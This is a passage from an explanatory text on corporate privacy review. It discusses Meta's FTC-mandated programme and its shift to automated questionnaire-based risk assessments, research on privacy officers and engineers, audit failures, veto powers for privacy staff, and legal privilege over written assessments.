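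Businesses must submit the first summaries by April 2028, so it is too early to know whether named approvers reject more projects or just ask for better paperwork before they sign.

### Meta: from reviewers to a questionnaire

Meta has run one of the largest privacy reviews in the world because American regulators required it. It first reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2012. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Meta paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a stricter order that took effect in 2020. The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. Its chief executive must personally certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies.

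For years, Meta's risk reviewers had to approve product updates before the company could release them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), drawing on internal documents, reported in May that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The teams themselves would then verify that they had met those requirements. Humans would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

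Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing them, and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". The documents that NPR saw suggested a wider scope, because the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", he said, according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said the system applies rules people have written in advance, such as rules on when a product must delete data, and sends any issue the rules do not cover to a person.

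The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software is probably better than a tired reviewer at applying a written rule about deletion consistently to every product. But it can only flag what teams report in the questionnaire. If a team doesn't realise that its new feature exposes teenagers' locations, it will answer "no" to the question about location data, and no rule will send the project to a human reviewer.

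Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, made a similar objection. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She argued that if a company wants both speed and quality, it will need more AI because people can do only so much, but that the systems need human checks.

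Meta's arrangement resembles a loan decision that a human reviews only on request, except that a refused applicant has a strong reason to ask for a review, while a product team that has just received an instant approval has none. Meta therefore depends heavily on its audits.

A random audit may find very little. Suppose a company automates 900 reviews a month and teams misdescribe their projects in 18 of them. If the company audits 45 of these reviews (5%), it will find about one of the 18 on average. It would probably do better to audit projects that use a new kind of data or affect children, whatever the team wrote in the questionnaire.

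In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance put the reported number at more than 100 in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that the company said technology could now handle routine work. Fewer reviewers may be enough if the automated system handles routine cases well, but a company that later finds its rules inadequate will have fewer experienced people to rewrite them.

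Meta and the FTC also disagree about who supervises the settlement. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for the company told a federal judge in Washington that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over it. If that argument succeeds, the FTC might have to ask a judge before changing what the review involves.

### What privacy reviewers and engineers tell researchers

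Interview studies conflict on how much company privacy staff achieve. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), the law and information scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries and found that some, particularly in the US and Germany, had real influence. These officers had access to senior management and worked with trained staff inside the business units, so they could raise problems while a product was still in development.

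Ari Waldman, another law professor, spoke to engineers and to lawyers at private firms for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), and his findings were different. Many of the engineers understood privacy narrowly, often as little more than security or a notice to users, and they hardly considered it in their design work.

Both accounts may be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers with a strong reputation, and such officers notice the projects that reach them, while engineers also know about projects that never did. Neither study measured whether privacy review prevented harm to users, so they are better evidence of where advice gets lost than of how much it helps.

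An outside audit is not always enough to justify approving a system, because an auditor who checks that a company follows its own procedures can miss a risk that those procedures do not cover. The accounting firm PwC, which assessed Facebook under the 2012 agreement, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

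### Should privacy staff have a veto?

If privacy staff can only advise, managers may overrule them whenever their objections would delay a launch. The lender's privacy specialist can point to the gap between 12% and 7%, but the head of lending can reply that marketing has already booked the advertisements. If the specialist could veto the launch, the head of lending would have to fix the model first.

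A veto also has drawbacks. Project teams may describe their plans vaguely to avoid a refusal, and they may stop asking for informal advice early on, when it is most useful. Managers may also feel that an approved system is no longer their responsibility. Ben Green similarly objects that a human reviewer can become an excuse for a flawed algorithm.

The lender could instead let privacy staff pause a project and allow only the chief executive to lift the pause, with written reasons. Privacy staff would not have to persuade the head of lending, and the decision would stay with management. The data protection officer (DPO) should not have this power, because pausing a project comes close to determining how the lender processes data. The DPO can take concerns about a project directly to the board.

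This works only if the chief executive takes the pauses seriously. If she lifts 19 out of 20, either privacy staff are stopping harmless projects or nobody is listening to them. The board could find out which by reading a few of the written reasons.

### Written reasons and legal privilege

Company lawyers may object to those written reasons because a sentence such as "our model refuses more good borrowers born abroad" could become an applicant's best evidence in court. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, so companies have an incentive to run the whole review through the legal department and mark every page confidential.

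Under California's rules, businesses leave lawyers off the list of contributors to an assessment to keep their legal advice privileged, as the National Law Review explains. They must still give the completed assessment to the attorney general or the state's privacy agency on demand, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank.

European companies are less certain that their lawyers' advice is protected, because the rules differ between countries. In EU competition investigations, the Court of Justice does not extend privilege to a company's in-house lawyers. Secrecy can also hurt a company that has to prove its compliance, as happened to Uber in Amsterdam.

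The lender should therefore record the refusal rates, the results of the analysts' trial and the reasons for the decision in the DPIA, and keep the lawyers' estimate of how a court would view the gap in a separate memo. If the chief executive launches against the DPO's advice, she should explain in the DPIA why she considers the risk to applicants acceptable. If she wrote only that "legal is comfortable", an authority would learn nothing about the applicants, and she might weaken the claim to privilege by revealing what the lawyers advised.
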